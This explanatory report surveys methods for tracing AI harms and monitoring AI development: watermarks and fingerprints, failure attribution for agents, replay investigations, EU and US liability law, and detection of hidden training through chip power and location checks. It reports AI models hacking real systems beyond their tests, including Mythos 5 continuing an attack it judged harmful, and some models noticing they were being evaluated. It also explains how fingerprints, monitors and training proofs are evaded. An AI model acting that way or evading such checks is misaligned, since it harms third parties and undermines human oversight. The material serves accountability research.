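A planted fingerprint can have a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer plants 20 questions, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer once in 1,000 attempts. An unrelated model would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more right. Even if further training erased 17 answers, the remaining three would still be strong evidence. The calculation fails if the answers aren't unusual, or if the unrelated model learned them from published copies of the original model's output.

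The operator of a stolen model can keep training it until the identifying answers disappear, block strange questions, or pass every reply through a second model. Investigators also use up their secret questions by asking them, because the operator can log the questions and train the model to answer differently. Researchers who claim that a fingerprint "survives fine-tuning" should therefore report how much training they applied and whether they were trying to erase the fingerprint.

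Natural fingerprints need no preparation. Every model's output has patterns, such as how often it uses one phrase rather than another, and an investigator can compare two services by sending them the same questions. Innocent explanations for a resemblance are hard to exclude, however. Two developers may have trained on the same web pages, which now contain a great deal of text from popular chatbots. A resemblance is a reason to investigate further, but by itself it doesn't show that anyone took the weights.

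A watermark can also help identify a service. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test that looks for a watermark's statistical pattern without the secret key. The test clearly detected SynthID-Text in an open-weight model to which the researchers had added it, but found no sign of it in Google's interface for developers. This matched Google's statement that it watermarked only the Gemini website and app. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check whether a service uses a watermark, but they can't check Anthropic's assurance that its watermark doesn't identify customers, because a separate key for each customer would look the same from outside, as Nemecek and colleagues explain.

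If an investigator has the weights of two models, she can test whether one descends from the other. Developers start training from random numbers, so if the models are unrelated, the 500th neuron of a layer in one has no special connection to the 500th neuron of the same layer in the other. In a model and its descendant, the two neurons usually remain similar. The investigator measures the similarity of all the matching pairs, then shuffles the neurons of one model 999 times and measures again each time. If the models are unrelated, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the highest score.

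A thief can defeat the simple version by shuffling the neurons, which he can do without changing the model's answers. The investigator then has to search for the best match between the two sets of neurons, and the simple argument no longer gives an exact false-alarm rate. She must also obtain the suspect's weights, perhaps through a court.

Distillation can be detected only from the copy's behaviour, because the copier trains a separate set of weights on the original model's answers, so comparing weights doesn't reveal it. A watermark in those answers may help. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) tested for the SynthID-Text watermark in 20,000 tokens from a small student model. Depending on the conditions, the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance ranged from about 10⁻⁶³ (overwhelming evidence) to 0.38 (no evidence).

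Tamim and Khan cite research in which copiers stripped the watermark during distillation, so the method is more promising against careless copiers than against those who expect it. They also point out that if a distilled model inherits its teacher's watermark, a detector may attribute the copy's text to the original. A victim of fraud could then wrongly trace a message to Anthropic's model when it came from an unauthorised imitation.

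### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

SynthID-Text adds its watermark as the software chooses each word and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that omits this step. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on models that people run themselves. Users can likewise skip an image watermark that is added after the picture is finished. Publishing the watermarking tools also lets attackers study them, and Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy in that case.

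Developers can try to train a watermark or fingerprint into a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can then retrain them, remove parts or merge them with another model, with no time limit and no oversight. A company can limit the queries of a customer it suspects of removing watermarks, but nobody can limit what someone does with the weights on a private machine.

When someone modifies an open-weight model and publishes the new weights, anyone can easily test whether the modified model came from the original by comparing the two sets of weights. The test is hard if the new weights are private and the model is available only through a chat window. Even a successful test may do little to identify who misused a model, because millions of people can legally download the same open weights. Knowing which model produced a fake therefore narrows the list of suspects far less than it would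 if the model ran only on its developer's machines.

### The same figures for two purposes

Suppose that 1,000 watermarked texts reach a platform. Ordinary users post 950 of them unaltered, and people who want to deceive have disguised the other 50 by translating them into another language and back. At the rates in *Watermark under Fire*, the detector finds 948 of the unaltered texts and about 12 of the disguised ones. The social-network engineer and the fraud investigator from the beginning would judge this result differently. The detector labels 96 per cent of the AI text, but it finds fewer than one in four of the disguised texts, which are the only ones the investigator cares about.

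Which result matters more depends on how much of the harm the 50 disguised texts cause. The figures also depend on how often the detector finds unaltered text. Nemecek and colleagues measured a rate of 39 per cent on short passages, and at that rate the detector would be of little use even to the engineer.

Engineers, investigators and prosecutors also differ in which errors they can accept. *Watermarking: from Impossibility to Auditable Compliance* (2026) proposes separate limits on falsely attributing a text to a model and on wrongly ruling the model out. An engineer can tolerate some false attributions if the label is mild and easy to appeal. An investigator looking for leads can tolerate more, since she will check each one, but a prosecutor can tolerate hardly any. Tamim and Khan judged that none of the three watermarks they tested met more than two of the five criteria that American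 federal judges use for scientific evidence.

Model tracing also depends on whether someone is trying to hide the source. A fingerprint that survives ordinary retraining is enough to show which published models descend from which, and to catch a company that breaks a licence without hiding it. If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's weights, the developer needs a fingerprint that survives deliberate attempts to erase it. The developer also needs a way to query the stolen model, which the thieves may never release to the public.

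## Tracing a harm to its cause

A watermark or fingerprint can sometimes show which model produced a harmful text or image. Victims and courts usually want to know more. They may ask which model caused the harm and who was running it, which agent or component went wrong, which training data or design choice led to the behaviour, and whether the harm would have happened without AI. An investigator can answer one of these questions confidently and know almost nothing about the others, though people often treat them as one. For example, OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face established whose models they were but not why they did it.

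### Finding the model and whoever ran it

The evidence is usually split between two parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the AI company or its customer. The AI company has detailed logs for each account but no efficient way to find one session among many from an outsider's description. In the Hugging Face case, the company had already contained the attack and begun to reconstruct it, and OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own tests, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. OpenAI later named an internal research model as the main cause. Investigators face much the same problem with human hackers.

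Even a company that searches its own logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three. Staff discovered a fourth only because they later gathered transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and noticed a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million with signs of internet access and Claude to review those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but nobody knows how many incidents the transcripts contained, so the result doesn't give a reliable miss rate.

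### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

Many researchers want to make this search easier by giving each agent an identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "agent ID", which holds information about one running copy of an agent, and ways to link the agent's actions to a person or company. An agent's internet phone call could then carry the identity of whoever controls the agent. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds digital signatures, which the agent makes with a secret key when it takes important actions. The log stores a hash of the input, so an investigator can later check what the agent received without the log containing private data.

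*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would also require a named human owner for every agent and link these records to the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain of actions and messages, with a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. It also suggests that organisations decide in advance who is responsible for what, so that accountability does not depend on finding a single culprit afterwards.

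There are more of these proposals than tests of them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, said it was too early to tell whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale. They would probably help most when a business deploys an agent openly and the agent makes a mistake. A criminal has no reason to register an agent and may steal someone else's key, so a valid signature could identify the wrong person. Websites could refuse agents without an identity, but they would first have to recognise them as agents.

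### Which agent went wrong

Developers often divide a task among several AI agents. One may plan, another search the web and a third write code. If the final answer is wrong, the agent that gave it may only have repeated another agent's mistake.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a measurable problem. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the earlier paper's cases, in which an agent retrieved a table of popular films at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked one film in the table, and at step 19 the system answered "five" instead of "six".

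The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them. This first study then tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

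Later methods do much better. Deng and colleagues map how each step used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards through it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one AI agent to build such a map and another to explore it while checking the original log.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
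|---|---|---|---|
| Best results in the original Who&When study | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, one hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text cases | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the improvement comes from tidier logs. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, an older Claude model's accuracy at identifying the exact step at fault rose from 21 to 48 per cent. Companies that want to investigate failures should consider how they lay out their logs as well as how much they record.

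The figures of 85 and 80 per cent come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures. The advantage of this method is that the cause of each failure is known without relying on an expert's opinion, but an inserted error may look different from one an agent makes by itself.

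In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), a simple word-counting program found the faulty step in 95 to 100 per cent of cases from the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, even though it scored each step alone and could not compare it with the others. On another dataset, a similar program found 66 per cent of inserted errors but only 20 per cent of natural ones, while the language model GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of inserted errors and 55 per cent of natural ones. A method that performs best on inserted errors may therefore be the worse choice for investigating a real accident.

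Deng and colleagues' method may not exploit such clues, because it used models without further training. Xu and Gao found that models trained on the benchmark's labels depended heavily on the clues, while models without that training mostly didn't. Still, the 53 per cent score on Who&When is probably a better guide to natural failures than the 80 per cent score. At that level, the method can help an engineer find a bug, especially since it came within three steps of the error in 72 per cent of cases, but it is far too unreliable for deciding who should pay compensation.

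Experts don't always agree on the right answer either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each failure. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, their agreement was 0.91 on customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps but 0.67 on programming tasks averaging 120. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that it often makes no sense to blame a single step. If one agent gives a wrong figure and another fails to check it, correcting either mistake would prevent the failure, so choosing the earliest error is only a convention.

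### Attribution by replay

A log can show that a mistake came before a failure, but not that it caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators should restore the system to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. If the failure then stops recurring, investigators have much better evidence that they found the cause.

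The restored copy must behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from runs in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. The restored copy departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed every difference. The restored copies had always agreed with each other, so an investigator who compared only copies would have missed the problem. The final outcome never changed in this test, so the flaw matters more for finding the exact step responsible for a failure than for checking whether the failure recurs.

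The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used replay after Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026. The model had described its targets as simulated during the attack, so an obvious explanation was that it had mistakenly believed they were.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The investigators made such a summary from just before a key moment and added facts indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could not harm anyone. They added the facts in random combinations of increasing size, so the experiment mainly shows the effect of more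 evidence, not of each fact separately. In parallel runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the investigators also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

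Correcting the mistake didn't stop the attack, which is strong evidence that an honest mistake wasn't the whole explanation. An explicit prohibition usually stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using "motivated reasoning", finding excuses for what it was already doing. This conclusion is less certain because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices.

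Investigators can also replay the same situation with a different model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that a separate analysis by Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. So the model itself made a large difference. One replay isn't enough to test a suspected cause, because even if removing it had no effect, there would be a 17 per cent chance that the attack would not recur. The chance of seeing no attack in two replays would be about 3 per cent.

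Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six ranged from 0 to 8 per cent. Several newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the investigators can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

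The model's behaviour and the test setup both contributed to the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Without internet access, the model could not have reached anyone outside the test. An investigator can fix that first to prevent a repeat, but finding out whether Mythos 5 is safe elsewhere requires asking what in its training produced the behaviour.

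### Which training data or design choice

The AISI team suspected that the cause was training that rewards models for completing tasks, but lacked the information and experiments to confirm it. A developer could test this by training two versions of a model that differ only in that reward and comparing them in the same scenarios. This would be very expensive for a frontier model, and a smaller model might not behave the same way.

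Training-data attribution tries to measure how much a particular training example contributed to a particular output. The ideal test is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that this is infeasible because each example requires a new training run.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For any text, software can calculate a gradient, a list showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. Suppose that a training example counted slightly more than it did. Training would then have moved the weights a little further in the direction that reduces the error on that example. If the same movement also makes a harmful answer more likely, the example gets a high score for that answer. In symbols:

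influence ≈ (gradient for the output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient for the training example)

H, the Hessian, describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to use approximations.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check estimates of how training data affects a model's outputs. The first is to train many models on random subsets of the data and see whether the estimates predict how the models' outputs differ. This tests cause and effect directly, but it is practical only for small models. The second is to check whether the method ranks documents known to contain a fact above others. This is practical for larger models, but a document can contain a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

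*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) tested a gradient-based method on a model with 8 billion weights, trained on more than 160 billion tokens of text. The method was better than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but worse at finding passages that stated a fact. In 2023, Anthropic researchers had estimated influence in models with up to 52 billion weights, but checking estimates at that size by repeated retraining would take too much computing power.

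*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites independent findings that influence functions are unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other independent tests on language models, in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed training examples or changed their weight. A high influence score can suggest which documents a developer should examine, but a court should not treat it as proof that one of them caused a harm. The harm may not have come from any single document. If thousands of similar pages taught a model the same harmful behavior, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

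### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A fraudster who used a chatbot to write a letter might have been able to write it without one. To measure how much AI adds, researchers can randomly give some people access to it and compare them with people who have only ordinary tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in summer 2025. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed a series of laboratory tasks, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much current models would add.

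Trials measure average effects, so they cannot show whether a product harmed a particular person. Suppose a harm happened to 3 in 10,000 users of a product and 2 in 10,000 otherwise similar people who didn't use it. About a third of the harmed users would have been unharmed without the product, but nobody could say which ones. For any one of them, the product would probably not have been the cause. It would be the more likely cause only if it more than doubled the risk. This also assumes that the two groups are similar. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, which would make a harmless chatbot look dangerous.

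### Why direct evidence is so scarce

Harm attribution has less direct evidence behind it than model security, provenance or compute monitoring, mainly because researchers rarely know the true cause of a real accident and so can't check whether an attribution is correct. By contrast, researchers testing a watermark know which texts carry it, and those who steal a layer of a model can compare it with the original. Researchers can insert errors to produce failures with known causes, but Xu and Gao's audit shows how misleading this can be. Most of the failures in these datasets are also wrong answers to questions rather than injuries or losses.

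Replay is the closest method to a direct test of cause. It worked for AISI because investigators could restore a computer's task from a saved record. It can't test whether a conversation harmed someone, because investigators can't return that person to their circumstances before the conversation. Companies also hold most of the relevant logs, and public incident databases seldom include them.

### When a court has to decide

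Courts have to decide cases with the methods available, so the law determines which side bears the uncertainty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some of it to manufacturers and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial update can bring an older system under the new rules.

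The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
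- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

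Suppose an AI health app advises a patient to take a dangerous dose and she falls ill. She can ask the company for the logs, and if it won't produce them, the court presumes that the app was defective. She doesn't need to find the faulty agent or training document. This gives companies a reason to keep good logs, since they will struggle to rebut a presumption without them.

The directive helps claimants much less when nobody knows which model was responsible, because they must still identify a product and someone to sue. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

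The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have filled part of this gap for claims based on a defendant's fault. Courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output, though the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Fault-based claims remain subject to each country's rules.

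In the United States the burden of proof generally stays with the claimant, and suits against chatbot makers depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway, which is the hardest thing to establish by technical means. The parents of the 16-year-old who died in April 2025 sued OpenAI in California that August. They argue that ChatGPT's design encouraged him to depend on it, and that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards.

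The test in California law is whether a product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have occurred without it. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state. The chat logs can show what ChatGPT told him and what OpenAI could have noticed, but not what he would have done without ChatGPT. A jury would have to judge that from his history, his messages and expert testimony.

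Such questions went unanswered in an earlier Florida case. A mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, before a jury could decide whether the design had caused his death.

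## Experiments on monitoring computing power

The main public tests of compute monitoring have used between one and eight chips, or a simulated data centre. They can show whether training leaves a detectable trace and what it takes to hide one, but not how well a monitor would work across a real cluster of 100,000 chips.

### Telling training from other work

To answer a query, chips run a calculation forwards through the model. In training, they also work backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then update the weights. Training therefore takes about three times as much computing as answering queries for the same amount of text, and uses more energy. The weight update also produces a distinct pattern in the chip's power use.

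Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for these traces in Nvidia chips' built-in counters, such as those for power, temperature and memory use. They read the counters once a second on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips each. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 1,610 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

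Both teams trained software on labelled examples of AI training and other work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe on the same type of chip but built the monitor only from recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unlike them. With this approach, inspectors don't need to guess how a cheat might disguise training. Kimpson then tested the monitor on recordings of open and disguised training.

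An inspector might get access only to the power supply of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated that case. Chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The paper's detection software tracks this rhythm even as it drifts.

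| Test | Scale | Overall result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1–8 chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | 1 chip | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, but only with sound reference recordings |
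| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected in five minutes | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

The detection rate of 43 to 87 per cent was measured against operators who had studied an earlier version of the detector. On other disguises it had not seen, Rahman and Tajdari's detector averaged 95.2 per cent. It did best on training spread over several chips, recognising at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised cases. That is encouraging because a frontier run has to use many chips, but the test used only eight chips in one server, and a frontier cluster can have thousands of servers.

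Gargiulo and Kulp added their extra rule after studying the disguise that had beaten their detector, so the 98 per cent figure is weaker evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet. Their disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take 139 to 326. In the simulation, the only disguise that worked hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. In separate small-scale training tests, it required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. Hiding training is therefore possible but takes substantially more time and compute, which matters most to an operator racing a competitor.

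Kimpson's monitor usually raised the alarm within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the test model had only 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. The result also depends on the reference recordings, because an operator who corrupted them could make the monitor miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. After a setup mistake, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and also raised no false alarms. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

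False alarms become a bigger problem with more chips. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of recordings that contained no training. If 100,000 chips were all doing permitted work, about 3,000 of them would look suspicious at any moment. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as chips in a large training run would. But similar chips doing the same unusual, permitted work might also raise false alarms together, and the single-chip tests could not show how often that would happen.

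A building-level meter has fewer signals to check. At the simulated false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five minutes, one site would produce about three false alarms a day. In the simulation, a single job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI work's peak power. A smaller training run among many other jobs would probably be harder to detect. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would trigger the alarm.

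Who can use these methods depends on who controls the equipment. A cloud company can read the counters on its own chips while a customer uses them. An inspector checking the cloud company itself would need hardware that prevents the company from faking the readings. An outside probe avoids that problem but requires access to the building and protection against tampering. It could also help someone steal sensitive data, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed model weights or users' text.

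### Recognising training and counting operations

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for measuring how much computing took place, rather than what kind. The study measured the energy used by Nvidia A100 chips. The energy used per operation can vary with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, and a power meter shows none of these.

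The limit on hidden work follows from the total energy:

hidden operations ≤ (unexplained energy) / (lowest energy per hidden operation)

Suppose a declared job could legitimately use anywhere from 100 to 140 kilowatt-hours, and it used 100. An inspector who saw a total of 140 would have no reason to object, even though the other 40 could have gone into hidden work.

In the worst case, the A100 measurements could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One disguised schedule hid at least 41 per cent. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could impose many more requirements, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions.

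If the 5.9 per cent limit also applied to a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the hidden computation could reach 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about 20 days. Although this is an upper limit and a real cheat might achieve less, it makes power meters a poor basis for the chip-hour accounts in verification plans, which have to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

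The two results are compatible. A power meter can detect the regular pattern of a large training run, but it cannot distinguish one legitimate operation that uses a lot of power from two that each use less. Inspectors could use power readings to decide which sites to examine, but would need other evidence to account for everything the chips did.

### Finding out where a chip is

To check a chip's location, a server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

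A signal in a typical optical fibre travels 200 kilometres per millisecond, according to the internet standards body IETF (2026). If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometres in both directions, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be no more than 900 kilometres away.

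A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be 3,000 kilometres away or in the next building on a congested network. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is close to a server, but it can't prove that the chip was smuggled. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators use location information to decide where to investigate, which doesn't require proof of smuggling.

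Trials suggest that location estimates are accurate enough to identify a chip's country in many cases. In a test on one server with Nvidia's B200 chips, 169 internet probes placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. An earlier method for locating ordinary internet users was accurate to an area with a radius of about 400 kilometres. That would be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Shenzhen from neighbouring Hong Kong.

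Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the check for the H100. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They acknowledge that operators can evade the check. It also doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so if a smuggler diverted a shipment before installation, the only sign would be the lack of reports from those chips.

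The method also relies on the secret key staying in the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities instead. In small-scale tests, this approach re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. A national register would have to distinguish millions of chips, including some that had aged or that their owners had altered.

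Nvidia has gone furthest in deploying location checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software, first presented in December 2025 as optional for customers, checks location by measuring communication delays to Nvidia's own servers. An Nvidia official described its accuracy only as comparable to that of other internet services, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia says the software supports older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin designs.

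On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many as in one large frontier cluster, and far more than any other monitoring test has reached. But wide use by co-operative customers doesn't show how well the software works when someone tries to deceive it.

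This explains part of the argument over the Chip Security Act, the American bill that would require location checks. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, calls location technologies brittle and untested at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

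Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's roll-out is better evidence that country-level checks are practical for willing customers. Still, as critics point out, nobody has published a large test against smugglers.

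### Checking a claim about training

Inspectors who know that a cluster trained a model may still need to check which data and how much compute went into it. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for this purpose. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the training data and the training settings. An inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Checking a few intervals takes much less computing than repeating the whole run.

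The results never match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training involves vast numbers of such sums, so the inspector has to accept small differences.

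In 2022 researchers exploited weaknesses in this comparison to produce false proofs with less computing power than honest training requires. In 2023 Fang and colleagues, who included several of the method's inventors, found attacks that needed even less computing power and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody could prove such a check secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

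Later methods give the developer less freedom. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data. Because a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, an inspector could also test whether a saved copy had been trained on the declared data. Their checks caught all the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time.

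In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh dealt with the rounding problem by recording how one chip rounded and making another round the same way. They reproduced the training of a 117-million-weight language model exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. A one-terabyte model, at two bytes per weight, would have more than 4,000 times as many weights. Saving it 1,000 times during training would take a petabyte of storage, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

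None of these experiments verified a frontier run. They also cover only the work that a developer declares, so inspectors would still have to account for the developer's other chips.

### Checking what a deployed model computed

A regulator who has tested a model may want to check that the company is serving that model to the public. The regulator could rerun some of the prompts on a trusted computer and compare the answers, but the same rounding differences can make them differ even when the model has not changed.

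In 2025 Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers in many places, published TOPLOC, a method for checking whether a provider ran the model it declared. While the model generates text, the provider saves a compressed record of the largest values the model computes internally. A checker runs the same text through the declared model and compares the values, allowing for small differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes for a 500-token answer. In the published tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of chip.

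Later that year, Karvonen and colleagues introduced DiFR, which can work without any extra record. Like Rinberg and colleagues' check for hidden weights, it compares the tokens that two computers generate from the same random seed. With 300 tokens, DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy with weights compressed to four bits each. A second version compares values inside the model and needs only two tokens.

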